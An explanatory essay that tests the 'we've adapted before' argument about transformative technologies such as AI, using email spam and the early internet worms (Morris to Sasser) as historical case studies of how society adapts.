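# The "we've adapted before" argument and when it fails for transformative technologies

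## What does the "we've adapted before" argument claim?

The "we've adapted before" argument is a common reply to warnings about a new technology. People who make it argue that earlier technologies also frightened people, that society learned to live with them, and that the newest one will very probably go the same way. The argument turns up in debates about weapons, computers, nanotechnology, genetically modified food and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Whether it is right matters more when the technology is transformative, meaning that it changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, or could. Wrongly dismissing the dangers of such a technology would do serious harm, and so would needless fear that kept people from using it.

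The political scientist John Mueller makes a recent version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026). In response to the claim that AI has a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade, he writes that "such extravagant concerns are hardly new". After the gas attacks of the First World War, a British prime minister and many others expected the next war to finish off European civilisation, but armies hardly used chemical weapons in it. H.G. Wells then declared that the end of everything was close. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of international relations, thought the world was moving inescapably towards nuclear war. Kitson (2026) makes the same argument about inventions in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, citing 1940s newspapers that described the first electronic computers as a controlled monster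 that might soon be in control.

Written out, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Earlier threats looked alarming when they were new.
2. Society absorbed each of them.
3. The new threat is of the same kind.
4. So society will absorb this one too, and it calls for no extraordinary action.

A danger may count as "absorbed" because it was never real, because it was real but by luck never arrived, or because people worked to reduce it. Mueller's examples are mostly forecasts of wars that did not happen, so they show how often predictions of disaster are wrong but provide little evidence about how societies cope with a danger once it arrives. The argument's conclusion is more modest than it may sound. It allows ordinary measures such as lawsuits, safety standards and police work, but rules out unusually costly or far-reaching ones, such as halting a technology, or restricting who may have it before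 it has done much harm.

### Three versions, and the evidence each one needs

Some people argue only that past alarms came to nothing, so this one will too. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, examined a version based on coffee, which people once feared and now drink without worry. He parodies the reasoning by arguing that because someone once wrongly believed halibut were not fish, AI is a fish. One example shows at most that alarm is sometimes mistaken, which hardly anybody denies. A long list could do more by reminding the listener of a sound rule of thumb, but the speaker would then have to show that false alarms outnumber the dangers people ignored, and Alexander lists some of those too, including tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. Examples that an advocate picked for the purpose are also not a fair sample. Alexander concedes that his own side does the same thing.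 For example, the AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to recall that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to get one, but that alone is little evidence about whether superintelligent machines are possible.

The record is also hard to score, because people can judge the same warning differently. Mueller treats the interwar fear of the next war as a failed prophecy, since European civilisation survived. Astral Codex Ten counts the Second World War among the predictions of mass death that came true. Both judgements are defensible, and which one a person picks partly affects what they conclude from the record. A track record can even support alarm. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) compares forecasters instead of threats, and argues that the people who gave the wildest warnings about AI have been right for ten years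 while those who called it a con or a bubble kept being wrong. That is a reason to take the warners' forecasts of AI progress seriously, but it is weaker evidence about how well society will cope, because someone can be right about the speed of a technology and wrong about its consequences.

A more serious version of the argument includes a mechanism for adaptation. In *Humanism, Ethics, and Responsible Innovation*, the technology-policy writer Adam Thierer (2020) argues that society "typically finds a way to find balance, adapt, and muddle through" by learning from constant trial and error. One of his cases is Google Glass, the camera-equipped spectacles that Google launched in 2013. Critics found them creepy and called their wearers "Glassholes", and Google withdrew the consumer product within two years. Thierer allows that the $1,500 price may have mattered as much as the criticism. For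 this version, a close look at how a few alarms ended matters more than a count of the alarms society has survived. Its defender has to show that the same process can work in the new case: somebody notices the harm, the news reaches people who can correct the cause ("feedback"), and those people still have time to act.

Thierer also defends a version about the burden of proof. Whoever wants to slow or stop a technology must show that its harms are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life and limb. Where the burden should fall depends on how harmful it would be to hold back a harmless technology compared with letting through a ruinous one. Thierer thinks holding back does enormous harm, because he regards stopping or even slowing technological change as a call for stasis, and he thinks stasis would ruin the species. Someone who thinks a short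 delay does little harm will place the burden elsewhere, and the history of coffee won't settle that disagreement. A critic could meet Thierer's standard by making a good case that the harms would be irreversible or catastrophic, so this version allows early action once that case has been made.

### How adaptation works

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as adjusting other parts of society to reduce the expected harm from a technology, while taking the technology and its spread as given. It contrasts adaptation with measures that change what developers build or who can get it, such as training an AI system to refuse dangerous requests. In climate policy, building a sea wall is adaptation, but cutting emissions is not, because it tackles the source of the problem. People often use the word more loosely, saying that society "adapted"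 when a government banned the product or the manufacturer redesigned it.

Bernardi and colleagues describe harm as a chain of events. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, a first harmful event follows, and that event has wider effects. Adaptation can interrupt the chain at any of the last three steps, through measures they call avoidance, defence and remedy respectively. Their running example is spear phishing, which means sending deceptive messages to particular people. A criminal uses a general-purpose AI model to write these messages automatically, hoping to get into an arms manufacturer's computers.

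Avoidance makes the attack harder to mount or less attractive. The company can make the names and contact details of its staff hard to find, and a credible threat of punishment may deter the criminal. Defence aims to make the attack fail once the messages have gone out. Staff learn to recognise them, software flags suspicious mail, and only a handful of employees can open the most sensitive files, and then only with a colleague's approval. Remedy limits the harm after the criminal has taken the files and sold them to a foreign state, which could now copy a weapon or study its weaknesses. If the company had seeded its servers with false documents, the buyer would not know which plans to trust. Governments could also make it less attractive for people with the relevant know-how to work for the buyer, since plans are often of limited use without it.

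A remedy works after the harm, but it may have to be prepared beforehand. The false documents, for example, have to be on the server before the thief arrives. Adaptation can be reactive, responding to harm as it appears, or proactive, anticipating it. As an example of proactive adaptation, Bernardi and colleagues cite two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, which funded work on hardening infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread widely.

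Either way, society has to keep repeating a three-step loop called the adaptation cycle. It identifies and assesses the risks, forecasting them where it can. Then it finds and compares possible responses. Finally, it implements the chosen ones and measures whether they worked. At the arms manufacturer, one cycle might involve mapping how an intruder would get in, comparing staff training with tighter access rules for cost and nuisance, introducing one of them, and then sending harmless test messages to see how many people still click. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to run this loop well. In common use, the word also covers the ability to recover from harm that isn't prevented.

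The loop can stall even when everyone knows what the problem is. Society took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after they were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues attribute such delays to a lack of shared understanding, weak institutions, and the difficulty of getting countries to act together. They add that a fast-moving technology may create problems faster than institutions can deal with them, and that some harms may become permanent if left unchecked even for a while.

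The cycle also makes past successes a weaker argument against present warnings, because it starts with somebody noticing a danger and warning others. If a threat faded because people became alarmed and acted, the good outcome is poor evidence that the alarm was unnecessary.

### Muddling through

Thierer's phrase "muddle through" echoes *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, a 1959 article by the Yale economist Charles Lindblom. It became one of the most cited articles in the social sciences and the classic defence of incrementalism, the view that policy does best by small steps corrected in the light of experience. Lindblom (1959) asks the reader to imagine an official in charge of policy on inflation. Using the textbook approach, which Lindblom called the "root" method, the official would rank every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, then list every possible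 policy, including the abolition of all markets and the abolition of all controls, and work out which one achieves the most. Using the more modest "branch" method, the official would aim at steady prices, keep an eye on a few other goals, and ignore most of the rest.

His case for the branch begins with the limits of the human mind. Lindblom (1961), in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, observes that the American federal budget ran to 2,000 pages, plus many thousands of pages of committee hearings, and doubts that any person or committee could make all the comparisons a full review would require. Splitting the work among specialists helps, but someone still has to fit the pieces together. People also disagree about goals. A politician who wants a tax cut for its own sake can vote for the same bill as one who wants it as a way to full employment, without the two settling their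 disagreement. He therefore thought officials do better to consider a few policies close to the existing one, to study only the points on which those policies differ, and to treat each choice as one in a series.

This means deliberately ignoring important consequences, which Lindblom admitted looks shocking. He answered that somebody else will attend to them. For example, a president plans a large road-building programme with defence and traffic in mind, without considering toll-road owners or religion. The toll-road owners complain in Congress and get changes. Years later the clergy notice that too many people are out driving on Sundays, and start looking for a way to win them back. Lindblom accepted that a neglected interest might prompt nobody to act for a decade, until the damage became plain. A decade of thin congregations is bearable, but a decade of some other harm may not be, and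 the example doesn't show how much a society can bear to lose before someone notices.

The method therefore depends heavily on being able to correct mistakes. Lindblom wrote in 1959 that a decision-maker who moves in small steps "often can remedy a past error fairly quickly". *Assessing incrementalism*, a 2011 review of the theory, treats this as one of the theory's five basic assumptions, and as one of the weaker ones. The University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?*, a teaching page on Lindblom's article, applies the assumption by advising decision-makers to keep future options open and schedule points for review and change. The idea is also harder to apply to technology than to policy. Lindblom's official chooses how large a step to take, but a society facing a new technology often cannot, since inventors, firms, criminals or a virus may determine how large the step is and when the next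 one comes.

### What counts as success

Comparing past cases requires a test of adaptation that is stricter than survival. We can say that adaptation succeeded if responses to the threat reduced harm to a tolerated level before it caused irreparable damage. If they reduced harm to that level only after such damage, they came too late, and if harm never fell to that level, they failed. Any kind of response counts, including bans and redesigns, but it must have caused the reduction in harm. If only luck prevented a disaster, the case is a near miss and doesn't count as successful adaptation.

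Thierer describes people finding "a new baseline or equilibrium" and changing their values along the way. That certainly happens, but the test requires the threat itself to shrink, so a harm doesn't count as "tolerated" just because people have stopped complaining about it. "Repair" cannot mean undoing every harm, because no one can repair a death and nearly every widespread technology kills somebody. Deaths within the level a society knowingly accepts, as it accepts some on the roads, do not by themselves fail the test, but large numbers of deaths above that level before a working response is in place do fail it.

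The length of the wait therefore matters. The response lag is the time from a threat's first harm to the point where a working response is widely in place. Bernardi and colleagues offer pedestrian accidents and smoking in the United Kingdom as typical cases of adaptation. In both, the numbers rose and then fell, and speed limits and road-safety campaigns partly explain the fall in pedestrian accidents. On a graph, both look like successful adaptation, but the total harm is the area under the curve, and two threats can end at the same low level after very different losses. The response to smoking came too late, however good the later figures are, because decades passed between knowledge and action. Smokers died during that delay, and the people who look back on the episode as something society absorbed are those who were still alive afterwards.

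## How was email spam brought under control?

Spam is unwanted email sent in bulk, usually to sell something or cheat whoever opens it. It is a good case for the "we've adapted before" argument because the threat was real and grew for years, yet most email users now rarely think about it.

Spam grew because sending it cost almost nothing. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham estimated that at best 15 in every million recipients responded, compared with 3,000 per million for a mail-order catalogue, and that spammers still made money. The burden fell on recipients, since a million people who each take one second to delete a message lose about 278 hours in total.

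In December 2003 spam made up nearly two thirds of email, according to figures from the filtering firm MessageLabs in AFP's *Bill Gates says spam will no longer be serious problem by mid-2005* (2004). The next month Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, promised at the World Economic Forum in Davos that "two years from now, spam will be solved", as quoted in CBS News's *Gates: Spam To Be Canned By 2006*. He was counting on making senders prove themselves by solving puzzles. Some puzzles would be solvable only by a human, while others would take a computer a little processing time, which hardly matters for ten messages but adds up for ten million. He also hoped for small fees on email, according to CRN's later article *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target*. Neither the puzzles nor the fees became a normal part of email.

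The forecast failed badly when measured by spam's share of email traffic. Cluley, in *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong*, noted that Microsoft later put spam at 97 percent of all email. By June 2015 the share had fallen to 49.7 percent among customers of the security firm Symantec, and The Verge reported that this was the first month since 2003 with less spam than legitimate mail. Kaspersky (2026), another security firm, put the figure for 2025 at 44.99 percent. These companies see different customers' mail, so their figures support only a rough conclusion, that spam's share rose steeply and then fell to about half.

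How much spam reaches the inbox matters more. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* puts Gmail's catch rate at more than 99.9 percent. If 450 of every 1,000 messages are spam, a filter that catches 99.9 percent of it lets through about one spam message for every 1,200 genuine ones. At 97 percent spam, the same filter would let through one for every 31. Google also reports that Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute, which implies that at most about 14 million a day get past it. For the 2.5 billion users reported in Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* (2024), that is one per user every five or six months. These are Google's own figures, and it can only count the misses it learns about. Still, Datamation's *Gates Predicts Death of Spam* also reported a softer version of Gates's forecast from a Microsoft spokesman, who said spam would fall to "a very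 manageable level". That did happen, though later than he said and mostly by other means.

### Blocklists and filters

The earliest widespread defence was the blocklist, a shared list of internet addresses that have sent spam. When a computer tries to deliver mail, the receiving server checks its address against the list and refuses the connection if it finds a match. At first, many spammers sent their mail through badly configured servers that would forward messages for anybody. Administrators closed these servers to outsiders or added them to blocklists. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) recounts that spammers then moved to free webmail accounts and to botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Blocklists are much less useful when the mail comes from thousands of ordinary homes.

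Filters examine the message itself. Graham first spent about six months writing rules by hand. Looking for the word "click" caught 79.7 percent of his spam, but it also flagged 1.2 percent of his legitimate mail, and the stricter he made his rules, the more legitimate messages he lost. He thought that for most users, losing a real message was ten times worse than receiving a spam. So he turned to statistical filtering. He did not invent the idea, as he told Haskins in an interview for the computing association USENIX, but his version worked well and was easy to build.

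Graham started with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, and counted how often each word appeared in each pile. If a word appears $b$ times in the spam and $g$ times in the legitimate mail, its spam probability is

$$p = \frac{b/n_{\text{spam}}}{b/n_{\text{spam}} + 2g/n_{\text{legit}}}$$

where the two $n$'s are the numbers of messages in the piles. The 2 deliberately tilts the result towards innocence. Suppose a word appears 400 times in the spam and 10 times in the legitimate mail. Then $p = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.005)$, or about 0.95. Graham never let a word go above 0.99 or below 0.01, so that no single word could settle the matter.

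When a new message arrives, the program picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15}}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15} + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_{15})}$$

A message counts as spam if $P$ is above 0.9. In Graham's mail, the word "sex" had a spam probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99. If a message is scored on only those two words, the product of their probabilities is 0.97 × 0.99 = 0.9603, the product of their complements is 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003, and $P$ is 0.9603/(0.9603 + 0.0003), or 99.97 percent. Adding a word that almost never occurs in spam, with a probability of 0.01, exactly cancels the 0.99 and lowers $P$ to 97 percent. A second such word lowers it to about 25 percent, and the message goes through.

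The method is called "naive" Bayes because it treats every word as separate evidence, even though someone who writes one of those two words is more likely to write the other. The 99.97 percent figure is therefore too high. This does little harm in practice, because the program only has to put the message on the correct side of 0.9, and Graham found that few messages scored near the middle.

Graham reported missing fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 with no legitimate mail lost, though he had tested the filter only on his own correspondence. The more important part of his design was a second delete button, for spam, which would add the message to the spam pile and so give the filter feedback from every user who pressed it. If spammers misspelled a word to get past the filter, the misspelling soon became stronger evidence than the original, because nobody else wrote it that way. Spammers also padded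 messages with innocent words, but they had to guess which ones to use, because those words differ from person to person. One advertisement got past Graham's filter because it mentioned Perl and Python, programming languages that came up in his ordinary mail. He pointed out that it probably wouldn't have got past anyone else's filter.

Neither spammers nor defenders won outright. Defenders repeatedly lost ground and then recovered it. For example, the testing organisation Virus Bulletin (2012) reported that the filters it examines had been catching less spam during 2012, but that many had recovered by November.

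### Checking who sent the message

Email's original design let anyone write any address in the "From" line, so a criminal could easily pose as a bank. Three standards now make that harder. With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain's owner, such as the bank, publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail, and the receiving server checks the message against the list. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server attaches a cryptographic signature, which the receiver verifies with a key the domain's owner has published. A message can pass either check for one domain while displaying another to the reader. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) therefore requires at least one of the checks to pass for the domain in the "From" line. It also lets the owner tell receivers whether to quarantine or reject messages that fail.

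The checks establish which domain sent a message, but not whether the sender is honest. A spammer can register a new domain and pass all three. Others send mail through legitimate companies' systems or accounts. Răileanu and Luca (2026), in *VBSpam email security comparative review*, describe an attacker who tried to frighten owners of Danish web addresses into "reactivating" them. The attacker put the threat into a ticket on Jira, a service-desk product made by the software company Atlassian, so Atlassian's system sent the message with a valid signature. Another criminal apparently took over a company's Microsoft 365 account and sent a fake purchase order from it. That message passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and the dangerous link was inside an attached Word document. The security firm VIPRE estimates that 33 percent of commercial spam in early 2026 came through hijacked accounts, according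 to TechRadar's *Nearly two thirds of spam came from US-based infrastructure*.

### Going after the business

Other defenders tried to make spam harder to send or less profitable. In November 2008 two larger networks disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting firm whose customers ran the control servers of several big botnets. Worldwide spam fell by more than half almost overnight. Within months, though, the botnets' operators had found new hosts or built new botnets, and spam was back to roughly its old level. Hosting was cheap and plentiful, so losing one supplier did not hold them back for long.

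Levchenko and colleagues looked for a part of the business that spammers could not replace so easily. From August to October 2010 they collected nearly a billion web links from spam, using feeds supplied by anti-spam companies and others, as well as botnet programs they ran in a controlled environment. Their software visited the advertised sites, and they sorted those selling medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software into 45 sales programmes. They then attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards, and 76 went far enough to show which bank was collecting the money.

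The business was spread across many countries. In one order, a botnet sent an advertisement for Viagra that linked to a domain registered in Russia. A computer in China directed the buyer's browser to a website in Brazil, which passed the buyer to a payment page in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan took the money, and the pills arrived from Chennai ten days later.

Spammers could replace most of these links cheaply. Domain names sold in bulk for under a dollar each, and there were thousands of hosting companies. Banks were harder to replace. Only 13 appeared in the purchases, and three of them handled payments for more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods, weighted by each programme's spam volume rather than its sales. Opening a new merchant account took days or weeks. Levchenko and colleagues kept buying for another four months. Many programmes changed banks in that time, but only one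 bank appeared that had not already been seen in the study.

They proposed that American banks that issue credit cards refuse certain payments to blacklisted banks. Investigators could update the blacklist with a few test purchases, faster than a spammer could open a new account, an advantage defenders rarely had. Trademark owners later made test purchases and complained to the card networks, and some sellers lost their accounts. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) cautioned that closing the three banks would not end spam, since spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. The study also left out pornography and gambling, and fraudsters who steal passwords don't need merchant accounts.

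Spam cost its victims far more than it earned its senders, so the victims could afford to spend far more on blocking it than spammers could spend on getting round the blocks. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Society thus lost roughly $100 for each dollar they earned, and the ratio would be higher still if it included costs outside the United States. A working-paper version put the ratio for car theft, a notoriously wasteful crime, at only a third of that for spam. Victims did outspend the spammers, and by 2011 the anti-spam industry was worth billions of dollars.

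### What success cost

Reiley and Rao also observe that filtering costs large providers less per message, which helped to concentrate email in a few companies. A provider with a billion users sees a new spam campaign within minutes and can block it for everyone, while somebody running a small mail server sees only a handful of the messages. In Virus Bulletin's test of May 2026, the free version of Rspamd, an open-source filter, caught 68 percent of the spam and wrongly flagged 39 of 1,177 legitimate messages. Small operators can buy a better filter, but they still have to satisfy the big providers. Although email began as a system that anyone could join on equal terms, a few firms now decide in practice whose messages arrive. According to Leave Me Alone, an inbox-cleaning service, Google advises senders to keep the share of recipients who report their mail as spam below 0.1 percent and to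 avoid reaching 0.3 percent.

Fraud survived too, and became more selective. In phishing, criminals often pose as a company the victim trusts. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026), from an industry group that collects phishing reports, counted 941 impersonated brands in the second quarter of 2026. Webmail and online software services were the most common targets, at 29.1 percent of attacks, up from 20 percent in the previous quarter. Stolen email accounts are valuable partly because mail sent from them passes the authentication checks used against spam. Kaspersky also describes criminals who insert fake forwarded messages into their emails to businesses to make a payment request look like part of an existing conversation.

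### Do filters still hold against AI-written mail?

Large language models can write fluent, personal messages at almost no cost, without the clumsy wording that once made many frauds easy to spot. Roman Dedenok, an anti-spam expert at Kaspersky, thinks they have "significantly amplified" the threat of targeted phishing, though this is his judgement rather than a measurement. Kaspersky recorded 15 percent more malicious and potentially unwanted attachments in 2025 than in 2024, but the figure does not separate messages written by models from those written by people.

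Filter performance is easier to measure. In May 2026, more than three years after spammers gained access to capable language models, Răileanu and Luca sent 97,781 spam emails through ten full commercial products and one open-source filter over 16 days. Eight of the ten commercial products caught between 99.898 and 99.988 percent of the spam and blocked no legitimate messages. Those eight also caught at least 99.84 percent of emails with links to phishing or malware sites. The published results probably overstate how well the industry performs, because half of the products in the test took part privately and their results weren't published. Filters have clearly remained effective against bulk spam, but most of the spam in the test came from organisations that collect it with trap addresses, which don't receive emails that criminals tailor to one company's accounts department.

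One reason is that modern filters rely on much more than the wording, including the sender's record and where the links lead, and a language model doesn't improve those. A person could have written any of the emails that Răileanu and Luca singled out as difficult. Those emails were hard to catch because they came through trusted services and kept the harmful part behind a link.

Defenders have the same tools. A language model that Google trained on spam and phishing helps Gmail block 20 percent more spam and reviews 1,000 times as many user reports each day, according to 9to5Google's *Gmail's latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024). Providers can also remove a message after delivery, once they learn it is dangerous, but this helps only if the recipient has not yet clicked. Microsoft (2026) calls such removal a "critical backstop" in a comparison of its own product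 with its rivals'.

### Why the responses kept up

The response to spam meets the test of successful adaptation because it reduced the harm to a level people tolerate and little of the damage was permanent. The response was slow, and spam outnumbered legitimate mail among Symantec's customers for about twelve years. That delay was tolerable because a typical message took up a second or two of its recipient's time. Defenders could release a mediocre filter, see what it missed and release a better one.

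Filter developers also learned of their mistakes quickly. When spam gets through, the recipient can recognise it and report it with one click. Wrongly blocked mail is harder to notice, which is why Graham worried about it so much, but the recipient can still find it in the spam folder. Because a few large providers handle so much of the world's email, a single update by one of them can protect hundreds of millions of people without their having to do anything.

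Defenders have few of these advantages against targeted fraud, even though it uses the same email system. One convincing invoice can cost a company a large sum, and the victim may not discover the fraud until the real supplier asks for payment, after the money has gone. The next criminal will send a different message to a different company, so even a prompt report gives the filter little to learn from.

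## Why did the early internet worms stop being a crisis?

Internet worms gave defenders far less time than spam did. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. It usually gets in through a vulnerability, which is a software flaw that an attacker can exploit. The usual remedy is a patch, a software update that removes the flaw. Between 1988 and 2004, a handful of worms disrupted universities, companies and public services within hours or minutes. Such outbreaks became rare after that.

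### From Morris to Sasser

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto an internet of about 60,000 computers, most of them used for research. It exploited flaws in two common Unix programs, guessed passwords, and used a feature that let people move between trusted machines without logging in again. Press accounts said it infected 6,000 computers. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, traced that number to an estimate for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that somebody had scaled up to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly estimated 1,000 to 3,000 infections, with losses between $100,000 and $10 million. The worm slowed computers severely but deleted nothing, and university programmers had cleared it from most sites within two days.

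Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001. Moore, Shannon and Brown tracked it in *Code-Red* by watching a large block of unused internet addresses. Nobody has a reason to contact these addresses, so a computer that does is probably scanning at random for victims. They counted more than 359,000 infected machines in under 14 hours, and cited an estimate that recovering from this worm and a successor cost $2.6 billion. An earlier version had spread slowly because a bug made every copy try the same list of addresses. Many of the infected machines seem to have been office computers whose users didn't know they were running a web server, since infections rose at about eight in the morning and fell when people went home.

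Slammer, which hit Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003, spread much faster than Code Red. The whole worm fitted into one 404-byte packet and needed no reply, so an infected machine could send out copies as fast as its connection allowed. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) puts the doubling time for infections at 8.5 seconds, compared with 37 minutes for Code Red. Slammer reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It contained no instructions to damage anything, but the traffic alone led to cancelled flights and cash-machine failures. Many network operators were blocking it within an hour, which relieved the congestion, but almost every vulnerable machine was already infected.

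Blaster followed in August 2003, spreading through a networking service built into Windows. Monitoring of unused internet addresses detected over 100,000 infected computers in the first week, but Microsoft later said that its removal tool had cleaned 8 million in January 2004 alone, so the true number may have been far higher. Nineteen research universities spent an average of almost $300,000 each on recovery in five weeks. Somebody released a second worm meant to patch the machines it entered, but it caused considerable damage too. Sasser exploited another Windows flaw in the spring of 2004.

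| Worm | Patch released | Outbreak | Time between them | Computers infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | After the outbreak | 2 November 1988 | None | 1,000 to 6,000 |
| Code Red | June 2001 | 19 July 2001 | Over three weeks | At least 359,000 |
| Slammer | July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | Six months | At least 75,000 |
| Blaster | 16 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | 26 days | At least 100,000 |
| Sasser | 13 April 2004 | 30 April 2004 | 17 days | No reliable count |

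From Code Red onwards, Microsoft had released a patch before each of these outbreaks, but too few people had installed it. Every day for five weeks, Moore, Shannon and Brown tested a sample of the machines that Code Red had infected. In late July the number of patched machines grew by only about 1.5 percent a day, despite heavy news coverage and a prediction that the worm would return on 1 August. The patched share rose quickly only after the worm did return, going from 32 to 64 percent. By mid-August the share was 66 percent in Britain and 13 percent in China.

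### Why a worm's growth levels off

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modelled Code Red with the logistic equation, which also describes simple epidemics. Let $a$ be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has already infected, and let $K$ be the number of new victims that one infected machine finds per hour at the start. The worm picks addresses at random, so as it spreads, more and more of its hits land on machines that already have it. Only a share $1-a$ of them find a fresh victim, which gives

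$$\frac{da}{dt} = K a (1-a), \qquad a(t) = \frac{e^{K(t-T)}}{1+e^{K(t-T)}}$$

where $T$ is the moment when half the vulnerable machines are infected. Early on, $1-a$ is close to 1 and growth is exponential. Once half the machines are infected, every second hit is wasted, and at 90 percent nine hits in ten are. For Code Red $K$ was about 1.8 per hour, so the worm needed about five hours to get from 1 percent of its potential victims to 99 percent.

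The equation also gives an early doubling time of $\ln 2/K$, or about 23 minutes for Code Red. The published figure of 37 minutes is longer, apparently because it measures how long one infected machine took to find one victim and ignores the scanning that new victims did in the meantime. The 8.5-second figure for Slammer seems to measure the same thing.

A worm's growth therefore levels off even if nobody does anything, because it runs out of vulnerable machines, so a flattening curve is no evidence that the defences are working. Defenders can lower $K$ by reducing the number of vulnerable machines. When Code Red returned in August, $K$ had dropped to about 0.7, and Staniford and colleagues inferred that owners had fixed more than half of the machines. That inference was probably too optimistic, because Moore, Shannon and Brown's direct tests found that only about a third had a patch at that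 point, and the worm infected some 275,000 machines that day.

Cleaning up infected machines does little to stop a worm that spreads as fast as Blaster did. The number of active infections doubled about every nine minutes at the start of the outbreak and halved about every 12 hours after the peak, so it grew about 80 times as fast as it fell. At those rates, roughly 79 of every 80 vulnerable machines would have needed protection beforehand to keep the outbreak from growing.

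### What the industry changed

During the Morris outbreak, people who noticed the worm did not know whom to tell, and some sites received conflicting instructions for fixing it. Many sites had disconnected from the internet to protect themselves, which also cut them off from news of the fix. William Scherlis, an official at the defence research agency DARPA, spent 72 hours coordinating the response with a colleague and then proposed a permanent team, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015). DARPA (1988) announced the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), with a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, less than six weeks after the worm. CERT gave users somewhere to report attacks and flaws, and put them in touch with experts who could write a fix. It did not block attacks itself, and it could not make companies act on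 the reports. Several software vendors still had no patch for the Morris flaws more than a month after the outbreak.

Microsoft changed its approach to security after Code Red and another worm, Nimda, led some customers to reconsider using its web server. On 15 January 2002, in a memo on "Trustworthy Computing" reprinted by The Register, Bill Gates told all employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with new features. *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing* (Olavsrud, 2002) reported that more than 8,500 engineers stopped their normal work for nearly two months to examine Windows code for security flaws, at a cost of over $100 million. The review missed the flaw that Blaster used. That flaw was also in Windows Server 2003, which eWeek lists as the first product Microsoft built from scratch under the new policy.

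Windows XP Service Pack 2, a free update released in August 2004, made computers harder to attack even if their owners had not patched every flaw. XP had always included a firewall, but most users never turned it on, so Service Pack 2 turned it on by default. The firewall blocked connections that the computer had not requested, including those Blaster and Sasser used to reach vulnerable services from outside. Microsoft's *Improving Resiliency with Windows XP Service Pack 2* notes that companies also benefited, because they often test a patch before installing it and need protection in the meantime. The firewall did not protect users who opened infected attachments, and it did not stop programs already on the computer from sending data out.

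Automatic updates fixed flaws that Microsoft already knew about, without waiting for owners to learn about the patches. A Microsoft official told Naraine (2005) in *Sasser* that 200 million customers were receiving patches this way by May 2005. Updates cannot help against a flaw that nobody has reported, and they reach only machines still connected to the service.

Memory protections targeted the buffer overflow, the technique behind most of these worms. A program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for incoming data. If it doesn't check the data's length, an attacker can send too much and overwrite neighbouring memory, including the address of the instruction the program will run next. The attacker can then point the program to code hidden in the data. One defence puts a secret value in front of that address and stops the program if the value has changed. Another, Data Execution Prevention,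 marks the memory that holds data so that the processor won't run anything stored there. Later versions of Windows also shuffled the layout of memory, which made it harder for attackers to know where to point the program.

These measures made many flaws much harder to exploit, but most of the measures arrived too late to explain why the worms died down. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *XP SP2* (2004), only certain AMD chips supported the processor-based protection in June 2004, and new Intel chips were about to follow. Most computers already in use could not benefit. Memory shuffling reached Windows users only with Vista, in 2007.

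### Better defences or different attackers?

A year after Sasser, there had been no comparable worm, and Microsoft credited its firewall, automatic updates and wider use of antivirus software. Marc Maiffret, whose company eEye had found the flaw behind Code Red, told Naraine that Microsoft's improvements had nothing to do with it. He thought worms no longer suited the people able to write them, because a big outbreak makes everybody install patches, which is bad for a criminal who wants to keep using compromised machines. He also said there had been about five major worms in five years, so a year without one was not unusual. This is a fair point, because if such worms arrived at random, once a year on average, more than a third of years would have none.

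Unprotected computers did not become safer, which suggests that attackers had not simply lost interest in breaking into computers over the network. Avantgarde's *Automated "Bots" Overtake PCs Without Firewalls Within 4 Minutes* (2004) describes a test in which six computers received 305,955 attacks in two weeks, and a poorly protected one was compromised within four minutes. Four years later, The Register's *Unpatched Windows PCs own3d in less than four minutes* (2008) reported a similar survival time.

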